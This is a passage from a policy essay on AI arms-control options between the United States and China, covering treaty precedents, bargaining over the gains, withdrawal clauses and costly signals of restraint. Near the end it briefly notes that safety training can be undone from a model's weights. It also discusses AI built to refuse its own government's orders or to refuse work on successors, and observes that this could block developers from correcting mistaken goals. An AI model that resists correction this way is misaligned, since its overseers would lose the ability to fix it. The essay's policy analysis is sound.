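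Under the Baruch Plan, Moscow would have had to stop catching up while Washington still held a monopoly, and trust Washington to give it up later. Under the Soviet proposal, Washington would have had to disarm first and trust inspections that did not yet exist. Neither government could credibly commit to doing its part. Stalin's own bomb project was under way and he may have been unwilling to accept any terms, so the failure does not prove that a better sequence would have worked. But a plan for AI in which the leader gives up its advantage last will meet the same objection. MIRI's proposed Council gives each power a veto, which avoids the dispute over punishment that Baruch's plan caused but makes punishing either power much harder.

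The research organisation Forethought suggests Intelsat as a more modest model. This international body, set up in 1964, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to their shares. The United States started with about 61 percent, and its share fell as others joined. An American government would find a similar agreement easier to sign than Baruch's plan, because it could lead the project while giving its partners a real say.

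The same feature makes it a doubtful way to prevent war with China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China did join Intelsat in 1977, but a minority share in a telephone network is a much smaller risk than a minority share in the world's most powerful AI. If the project began with only the United States and its allies, Beijing would face a stronger rival. To reassure China, the members would have to give it either a place in the project with real power to stop misuse or a firm guarantee from outside.

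If China did join, a joint project could in principle give it the protected share in every later year that B lacked in the example. The project's weak point is physical control. A host government could seize the data centre, and a spy could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Spreading the machines among several countries would make seizure less useful but stealing the weights easier.

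Scher and colleagues object to such projects for now, but for a different reason. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that an international body would know no better than a company. They would consider a globally monitored project once that problem was solved. If states can already control their AI, deciding who gives it orders is the harder problem.

### Giving up particular capabilities

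Some capabilities matter far more for war than others. An AI that can locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or break into the networks that carry launch orders, threatens a state's ability to retaliate. If states gave up those capabilities, they could keep most of the economic benefits of AI and still remove much of their reason to fear each other.

In the example, suppose such a ban limited A's future chance of winning to 0.7 instead of 0.9. That is a moderate shift, so the ban would work best alongside a forum where the weaker side has real bargaining power.

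The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a limit of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences because a state with good defences might be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop whatever retaliation remained. Both countries went on developing missiles and computers. The treaty limited large, visible objects, and it required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

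AI involves fewer objects that can be photographed. Finding submarines, for example, takes both software to interpret data and sensors in the sea, the air or orbit, and only some of the sensors are visible from space. States could agree to keep underwater drones and sensors out of the areas where each other's missile submarines patrol. Their navies would resist, because they use the same equipment to find submarines that threaten their surface ships, and because naming the areas would reveal where their own missile submarines go.

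Offensive cyber capability is harder to limit. Governments use the same skill to find flaws in their own networks and their rivals', so none would willingly give it up. It also tends to emerge unintentionally, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking. British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3 show that evaluators can measure the skill, but a state that discovers it by testing a finished model already has the forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues want to stop training early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

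A ban on capabilities would still cover narrow programs that a limit on training could miss. A program that searches sonar recordings for submarines, for example, may need far less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and perhaps less than 10²². In that case, MIRI's compute thresholds would not stop it, even though it could destabilize nuclear deterrence more than a much larger general model could.

### Promising not to use AI in certain ways

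Limits on use do not restrict what states develop or which weapons they hold. The main candidates are promises to keep humans in control of nuclear and other major military decisions, not to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems, and not to strike first with weapons that AI helped to invent.

A government gives up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. The promise mostly reassures each side that the other will not adopt a reckless system. It is weakest in a crisis, when states would feel most of the pressure Horowitz describes to act at machine speed.

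India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations is a partial precedent for a ban on attacking command systems. The two countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, but no state would give its rival a list of secret command posts. Some warning satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Spying further complicates such a ban, because code planted in a network to read its traffic can often disable it as well.

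A ban on first strikes with AI-derived weapons is difficult to define. Before long, almost every new weapon will be developed partly with AI, so the ban would become a promise never to strike first. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials doubt that it would keep that promise in a war. The more fundamental problem is that a state would be promising how it will behave once it is stronger, and rising powers struggle to make such promises believable.

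Governments find limits on use easy to sign because they give up no technology and need not admit inspectors. Their companies can carry on as before, and a loose phrase such as "human control" lets each side keep its existing policy. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. They note that it does not try to stop anyone from testing such a system or making one by accident. Most governments find that omission attractive, although it is a flaw for MIRI's purposes.

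Promises about how military AI will be used are hard to check. An inspector can count chips or missiles, but the difference between a system that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting, which a state could change minutes after the inspector left. To check that setting, the inspector would need access to military networks, and might find weaknesses there that the inspector's own government could use. Even when a system does require approval, an officer who has thirty seconds to approve its recommendation may have no real chance to disagree.

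### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly accepted some limits on the use of AI in general terms, but nothing comparable on its development. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only nuclear use and provides no way to check compliance, but both governments described it the same way in their published accounts.

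President Trump's meeting with Xi in Washington in September 2026 gave little sign that more would follow. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The two leaders did agree to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). In official American usage, this term now means AI in general and is unrelated to MIRI's definition.

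They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which differ more than they seem to:

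- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would cover an automated gun that shoots down an incoming missile.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This leaves out small actions, and somebody would have to decide which ones are major.
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A president who ordered a war would satisfy this rule, even if machines then chose every target.

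Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), posted on the Chinese government's website, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or guardrails. The account attributes this call to Xi, whereas elsewhere it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. Keeping AI under human control addresses the risk of runaway systems, but Bessent was talking about war, and a government in full control of its AI could still order it to attack.

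The omission does not show that Xi rejected what Bessent described, because Bessent took part in the meeting and a summary can leave things out. But a promise that appears in only one side's account is a weak basis for complaint if the other side breaks it. When The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the talks, China had published an official account but Washington had not.

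Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They may intend to negotiate limits, but nobody has published any. The phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and comes from an interview that Trump gave to NBC after the meeting. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which draws on Reuters, reports him as saying that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimum basis. When asked what that meant, he said that they had not gone into definitions. The following day he told reporters that the two would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply.

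Hours before he met Xi, Trump had told the summit that the United States would not let anyone control or stifle SI. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on reports from the White House press pool, has "robust regulation" instead. In the first version he rejects rules made by international bodies, and in the second he rejects strict rules from anyone. Either position would exclude a treaty like MIRI's, but not necessarily a loose promise between two presidents about military use, which may be why Trump could make both statements within two days. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposed, but Xi did not propose limiting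 development either when he called for coordination.

The presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration. China posted it in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) and the United States in The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the Chinese posting, the leaders reaffirm that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI in nuclear decisions, although the topic would have fit naturally there.

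Bessent's interview also shows why this kind of agreement came first. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Both countries can keep the agreement and still develop AI as fast as they like, so it does almost nothing to prevent a shift in power.

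Promises about how AI is used are still worthwhile because they could reduce the risk that a false alarm or an automated response starts a war. The next step most likely to succeed would be to protect each side's ability to retaliate, starting with equipment that the other side can see. Limits on development would address the cause of a preventive war more directly, but neither government has shown that it would accept them.

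| What the agreement limits | Effect on the shift in power | Main costs | How it could fail | Accepted by the US and China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development: ceilings on training, limits on research | Slows or stops gains from better models, but existing models can still spread | Lost benefits from AI, intrusive inspection, a frozen gap between the two powers | Secret projects, states outside the treaty, methods that need less computing power | No |
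| Ownership: one joint international project | Shares the gains if both powers belong, but widens the gap if one stays out | Loss of national control, disputes over votes and the order of concessions | The host seizes the machines, a member steals the model, a rival bloc forms | No |
| Capabilities: finding hidden nuclear forces, offensive cyber | Reduces the part of the shift that threatens retaliation | Loss of tools that also serve defence and conventional war | General models acquire the skill anyway, and software is easy to hide | No |
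| Uses: human control, no attacks on command systems, no AI-derived first strike | Almost none, though it lowers the risk of accidental war | Little in peacetime, some loss of speed in war | Vague terms, a changed software setting, pressure in a crisis | Human control of nuclear use (2024). Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent (2026) |

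## Dividing the gains, choosing members and planning for exit

Two governments can agree that they need a deal and on what it should limit, but still fail to sign one because they disagree about how to divide the gains. They also have to decide which other states to admit and how the arrangement will end.

### Fair divisions that add up to too much

Suppose that A, the stronger AI power, and B could get 100 units of benefit from AI between them if they cooperated. Without a deal they would waste much of that on arming against each other, and A would end up with 40 and B with 20. The bargaining range gives A between 40 and 80, and several rules for choosing a division within it sound fair:

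- Split the surplus equally. Cooperation adds 40 units to the 60 that the two would have anyway. Each takes half of the addition, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.
- Divide by strength. A would have twice as much as B without a deal, so it gets twice as much with one, about 67 to B's 33.
- Take equal shares, 50 each.

A gains most from dividing by strength, and B from equal shares. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands total about 117, there is no deal, and they fall back to 40 and 20. This can happen even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and neither expects the other to cheat. A larger prize would not help, because A would still demand two thirds of it and B half, which add up to more than the whole.

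Game theorists have tried to find a rule that everyone should accept by listing the properties a reasonable rule would have. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two of the results. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the example, the product is largest when each side gains 20, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The Nash solution is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats both sides alike, gives the same answer whatever units each side uses to measure its benefit, and does not change when someone removes options it would not have picked. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops that last property and gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

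Here either side could gain at most 40, so both solutions give A 60 and B 40. But suppose that some of the benefits have military uses and A will never let B have more than 40 units. The Nash solution stays the same. B could now gain at most 20 while A could still gain 40, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. Two honest advisers using different rules could therefore recommend different terms from the same facts.

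The choice of rule also affects what governments do before the talks. If A built up its AI until it could get 50 without a deal, an equal split of the surplus would give it 65 instead of 60. Both sides would therefore have a reason to build up their AI before negotiating. Equal shares remove that reason, at least until A can get more than 50 without a deal.

Torges uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky to model two AI developers in a similar position. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but they prefer different composers. If one visibly commits to a concert, the other follows, because going alone is worse. If they choose at the same time, they may end up at different concerts. If they choose every week, one may go alone for a while in the hope that the other will give way. Torges thinks a close race resembles the simultaneous version, because each developer settles on a design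 before seeing what the other has chosen. He also worries separately about AI systems with different ideas of fairness, which is closer to the case of A and B.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that such rules can conflict even in a simple game. In its version of the game, meeting at Bach is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, meeting at Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going alone is worth nothing. The players maximise their total payoff by choosing Bach, but maximise the worse-off player's payoff by choosing Stravinsky. They maximise Nash's product, the two payoffs multiplied together, by tossing a coin between Bach and Stravinsky, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

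In one set of experiments, learning programs that could follow several norms of fairness cooperated more than programs that followed only one. But if A knew that B would accept any of the three divisions above, A would hold out for 67.

### Settling on a number

Bargainers often agree on an outcome, now called a *focal point*, because it stands out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why. In a typical negotiation, each side would rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Talks can end only where neither side expects the other to concede further. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can hold firm at 50, but one who drops to 49 seems willing to keep conceding.

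The idea is best known from a puzzle about two strangers who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that open negotiations also need something to bring the two sides' expectations together. When governments decided how to fund UNRRA, an international relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many complicated formulas and settled on 1 percent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula, so its simplicity may not have been the only reason they chose it.

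Much of the skill in negotiating therefore lies in setting the basis for dividing the gains. If American and Chinese officials divided them in proportion to the computing power of their leading laboratories, an estimated ratio of 16 to 1, the United States would get about 94 percent. If they divided them by population, China would get about 80 percent. If they treated each other as equal nuclear-armed states, they would start from an even split.

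Experiments suggest that rival focal points are an obstacle to agreement. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews one in which two players had to pool four aces to earn £10 and then each demanded a share without talking. When each held two aces, 95 percent asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, 48 percent of the players with one ace still asked for £5, while at least 36 percent of those with three asked for £6 or more. If these players were paired at random, at least 17 percent of the pairs would demand more than £10 in total and get nothing.

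Even a slight conflict of interest can make a focal point much weaker. In another experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, pairs tried to pick the same one of two options, and one option had a more obvious label. When both options paid both players $5, the expected rate of agreement was 64 percent. When each option paid a different player ten cents more, it fell to 38 percent. Diplomats should do better because, unlike these players, they can talk to each other, but their conflicts of interest are also much larger.

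The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, which roughly followed their existing strength. Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but its government accepted 60 percent, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. By the 1930s Japan was demanding equality, and it left the treaty when it didn't get it. Dividing the gains from AI by current strength may likewise not satisfy a state that expects to become stronger.

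### What the leader can offer

The 1922 treaty shows how negotiators can get past a dispute over one number by adding something else to the deal. The two sides can also apply different rules to different goods. For example, equal votes on a governing body would let B claim equality, while dividing computing power by strength would let A claim that its lead had counted. Torges notes that standing forums make such trades easier because they cover several issues at once.

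In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide what states could share into the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which takes the US perspective, adds security guarantees and a say in decisions. It also distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from sharing power, which changes it.

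| Offer | What a trailing power gains | Why a leader might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A share of AI profits | Income it can spend as it likes | Companies and taxpayers object, and the money could pay for a rival AI programme |
| Access to the best AI models | Faster growth and research without the cost of building the models | Users could misuse the models or copy them |
| Computing power | The means to build and run its own AI | The leader's advantage shrinks directly |
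| Side payments, such as lower tariffs | Gains that do not depend on how AI develops | Other industries bear the cost, and the rival may come back for more |
| Security guarantees, such as help with defences or a promise not to build certain weapons | Some protection against what it fears most | The leader loses options in a later conflict |

The features that make an offer safe for the leader often make it less valuable to its rival. *Sharing the AI Windfall* says the leader could keep control by sharing models one to three generations old, limiting their speed, monitoring their use, or providing them over a connection it can cut. A government that depended on such a connection could be pressured in every later dispute. Clare and colleagues list this dependency among the main obstacles for states that want to develop AI on their own terms.

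They also point out that markets may spread many of the benefits anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. A leading state cannot get much in return for offering something its rival can already download.

Income and model access may be enough to bring smaller states into an agreement, but they are unlikely to persuade China to stop developing its own most advanced AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that persuading China would probably require sharing power, since otherwise the United States could keep the technology, break its word and leave China with little. Many American politicians would refuse to share power because it means giving up part of the lead that the agreement was supposed to preserve. The two governments also could not simply adopt an existing scheme, because AI governance still lacks systematic ways to share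 benefits, according to *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025).

States can agree more easily on how to divide the gains before anyone knows who will win the AI race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it won. A state should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, because the first portion is worth more to it than later portions.

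Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 64 percent, and a rival with a 20 percent chance should accept anything above 4 percent. Even if the rival overestimated its chance as 50 percent, it should accept anything above 25 percent, which still leaves room for a deal.

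Torges also argues that today's AI developers know so little about which arrangement would favour them that avoiding conflict matters more to them than the exact terms. This reason to agree disappears as it becomes clearer who will win. By then the winner also has less reason to keep its promise, so an early deal is useful only if the parties can make it binding.

### Two powers or many

Every additional member brings its own interests and idea of fairness. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all would accept it would be 81 percent for two governments, 35 percent for ten, and 3 percent for the 33 in Finke's imagined treaty between NATO and China. Allies often follow a leader, so the real odds would fall more slowly. Changing the terms later would also become harder as membership grew.

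For this reason, Scher and colleagues would keep their Executive Council small, and expect any later members to be states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The United States and China could put pressure on other states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme in which an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If both took part, few other countries could accept the loss of trade that came with staying out.

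Countries that join under pressure may do only what they have to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and offered the others help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire such weapons. India considered this discriminatory, did not join and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Middle powers have a claim to more than good treatment because the two leading AI powers need some of them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Other countries could host data centres for a state that wanted to evade the limits. Middle powers would also suffer in a war between the two AI powers without having had a say in the terms meant to prevent it.

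*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project open to any state that signs, so that countries that would be bystanders in a race could influence the technology and share its benefits. Middle powers might also help without the leading AI states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make falling behind less dangerous. A state losing the race could turn to the coalition instead of sabotaging the winner. Building systems capable enough to make this a useful alternative would be expensive, and Washington and Beijing would each suspect the coalition of favouring the other.

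A proposal for *multi-sovereign deterrence* would give middle powers much more. An international organisation would gather most of the advanced chips at a few monitored sites, and a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch the chips off. European states could start the organisation and leave it open to others. The low threshold is meant to stop the two strongest members from protecting a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore it.

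In a group of ten, three middle powers could then stop work that both the United States and China wanted to continue. The plan would also move towards allocating computing power by population and need. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so it would have to give up most of its advantage. An American president seems unlikely to agree to this while the country leads.

An agreement could reasonably begin with just the two AI powers, because a war between them is the main danger. The states that make chips and chipmaking machines should join next, since a limit on computing power depends on their cooperation. Other states could have access to the benefits and a right to be consulted, but no veto.

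### Knowing when to stop, and leaving early

Members may end a treaty because it has achieved its purpose, or one of them may leave before then. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none defined what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set rules for members leaving early.

Finke assumes a ceiling on the computation used to train AI, which the members would raise in steps as they met agreed conditions. A good condition should hold only when the risk really has fallen, and members should be able to verify it. It should also leave them enough sovereignty that they are not driven to break the agreement, and preferably have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven options:

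| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay unless all agree to end them | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
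| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A body set up to specify the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness is the only option with high accuracy, but it is hard to measure. In one test, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The incident condition can be manipulated, because anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If a global project needed a particular state as a member, that state could prolong the limits by refusing to join.

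Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If members have not agreed on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The ozone treaties followed a similar sequence. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI is developing faster, Finke wants the restrictions to apply from the start.

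The plan needs changes if its main purpose is to prevent war. Finke requires its conditions to cover runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, but not the balance of power. A state that expects to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse. Its rival would know when they might lapse and might prefer to act first, like the declining state in the earlier example of shifting power. The plan would be safer if the limits continued until both governments agreed to relax them, and if the conditions included secure nuclear retaliation on both sides.

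Few governments would sign without some way to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The United States has twice left a major arms treaty on six months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed a member to withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", and each member could judge this for itself. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, saying that the treaty hindered defences against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia objected but could not stop him. The treaty ended in June 2002, and within days American crews began work on interceptor sites in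 Alaska.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a member, could build as many such missiles as it liked. In February 2019 Washington suspended its obligations and gave notice that it would withdraw, and Russia suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended in August, and the United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

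Neither notice period changed the outcome, though both gave the other side time to prepare. Notice can sometimes also leave time for talks that stop a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed it had to wait only the one remaining day. A state can also avoid the wait by suspending a treaty, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

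The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Missile defences take years to build, so Russia still had time to adapt after the treaty ended. With AI, six months is almost as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese models. A state with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed could complete a training run a hundred times larger than MIRI's proposed ceiling in about three weeks. If the chips stayed in place, a rival would get little warning beyond the notice period.

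A longer notice period would help only if the departing state respected it. Physical delays are harder to ignore. If members had stored some of their chips under joint guard, or had never built the largest data centres, a state that left would need months or years to pull ahead, so its rival would have less reason to attack on the day the state gave notice.

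## Making a promise of restraint believable

In the worked example, B keeps the peace if it can count on a third of the pie in every later year. A would promise this, but B knows that from next year A will be strong enough to take that share back. A therefore needs to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe it will keep.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could commit itself in this way. Under their strategy of *restraint*, the country could keep developing AI that might give it a decisive strategic advantage, but would convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that governments should weigh this strategy against the alternatives, but do not claim that it is the best way to prevent a war.

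### What A gains by breaking its word

Once A has pulled ahead, it can gain a third of the pie every year by breaking the promise. At a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth (1/3)/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.3 years of the whole pie. A penalty can deter A from breaking the promise only if A would lose more than this.

A penalty large enough to deter a state today may be too small later. Suppose A agrees to forfeit assets worth four years of the pie if it breaks its promise, and this is enough to deter it at present. If AI then makes the pie ten times larger, the third that A could take is worth about 33 years of the old pie, roughly eight times what it would forfeit. A state that dominates the others also has less reason to worry about losing allies or trade. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

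The other obstacle is called the *type shift problem*. A government's intentions can change because new leaders take office, or because the same leaders want more once dominance is within reach. Nobody has ever held this much power, so a politician's past behaviour is weak evidence of what he or she would do with it.

Even a small yearly risk that A's government will turn aggressive can lead B to attack. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance of this in each later year, and that an aggressive government would take everything from then on. The promised third is then worth about 2 to B today instead of 3, and B attacks. To keep the peace, A would have to promise about half of the pie, but A would then gain more by breaking its promise, the equivalent of five years of the pie.

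### Four kinds of costly signal

A *costly signal* is an act that shows a state's intentions because it costs something to perform or to go back on. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) identifies two more by asking when a state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions.

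| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Possible use in a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would disgrace a government that broke it |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | An expensive research centre built as a gift to the rival |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of that centre |
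| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit that a third party holds |

In their appendices, Patell and Guest compare the four using a simple game. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Only an aggressive A would gain from using it.

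Tying hands can stop even an aggressive A, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. But B learns nothing about A's character, because both kinds of A make the pledge and keep it. If only a restrained A made the pledge, an aggressive one would copy it to avoid being attacked. The one exception is an aggressive A so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B could catch up, that it would rather fight at once than bind itself. In that case, B could treat a refusal to make the pledge as a warning.

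Breaking a public pledge usually damages a government's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to deter cheating. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Some deterrent would remain, since leading a prosperous world may be more attractive than ruling it as a tyrant.

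A record of restraint makes a pledge easier to believe, but the recent American record is mixed at best. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that overseas raids and threats to seize territory marked the first year of the second Trump administration.

Sunk costs, which A bears whether or not it keeps its promise, do not make the promise believable. In the worked example, war now is worth 4 to A. If A gets the whole pie this year and a third of it afterwards, and keeps its word, peace is worth 6. An honest A would give up as much as 2 to avoid the war. An A that plans to take everything from next year expects 9 from peace, so it would give up as much as 5. A dishonest A will therefore match any sacrifice an honest one would make. Only a dishonest A would give up more than 2, so a very lavish gesture should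 make B more suspicious.

Promises of restraint reverse the usual logic of costly signals. A state that is bluffing about its willingness to fight may decide that mobilising its army is not worth the expense. But a state that intends to break a promise of restraint has the most to gain from being believed.

Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek estimates that one base in Europe costs about $260 million a year to maintain. In the worked example, payments of 0.2 a year starting next year have a present value of 1.8, which either kind of A would pay. If A could stop paying once it was dominant, deception would cost it even less.

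Reducible costs are more promising. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters before a war. The shelters are expensive, but the state recovers some of the cost through lower casualties if it fights, so building them makes its threat more believable. Patell and Guest apply the same mechanism to a promise not to attack. A would pay a deposit and get it back by *not* attacking. If A attacked, it would suffer a material loss whether or not voters or foreign governments were angry. The deposit would still have to be worth at least as much to A as dominance.

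Experiments offer some support for costly signals. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the prospect of damage to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. Quek tested signals of resolve instead of restraint, and found that all four kinds of costly signal made a state more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected their judgement of a state's resolve. But how credible the politicians found the signals varied a lot with their general views of foreign policy, so a promise that reassures one Chinese leader might not reassure a more hawkish successor.

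### Making dominance impossible

A *foreclosure guarantee* makes a feared future action impossible or very hard, not just less attractive. If it worked, it would not matter how tempting the action was or what kind of government was in power. The United States could offer one by building AI that lacks the most threatening capabilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other states, even if the US government orders it to.

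Developers don't yet know how to build either kind reliably. Threatening capabilities can emerge unintentionally, so developers would have to find and remove them. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse. A rival would also need to check that the United States had no secret system without the guarantee.

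A guarantee could leave gaps even if the AI obeyed it perfectly. An AI that refused to design weapons might still discover a new material or sensor, which engineers could then use in a weapon without its help. To prevent this, the United States would have to give up much useful research.

AI also helps to build its successors, and the next system might not include the guarantee. Each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacked it. But developers need to be able to change an AI's goals if they discover a mistake, and a refusal meant to preserve respect for sovereignty could also preserve a harmful principle.

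Limits built into chips might help make a promise of restraint believable, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between guarantees that keep the balance of power roughly as it is and guarantees that protect other states' sovereignty and nuclear deterrents even if the balance shifts. Restraint requires only the second kind, so the leader could keep its lead.

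### What Washington could do without new technology

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no technical breakthrough. They think each would be too weak alone, but several together might be enough.

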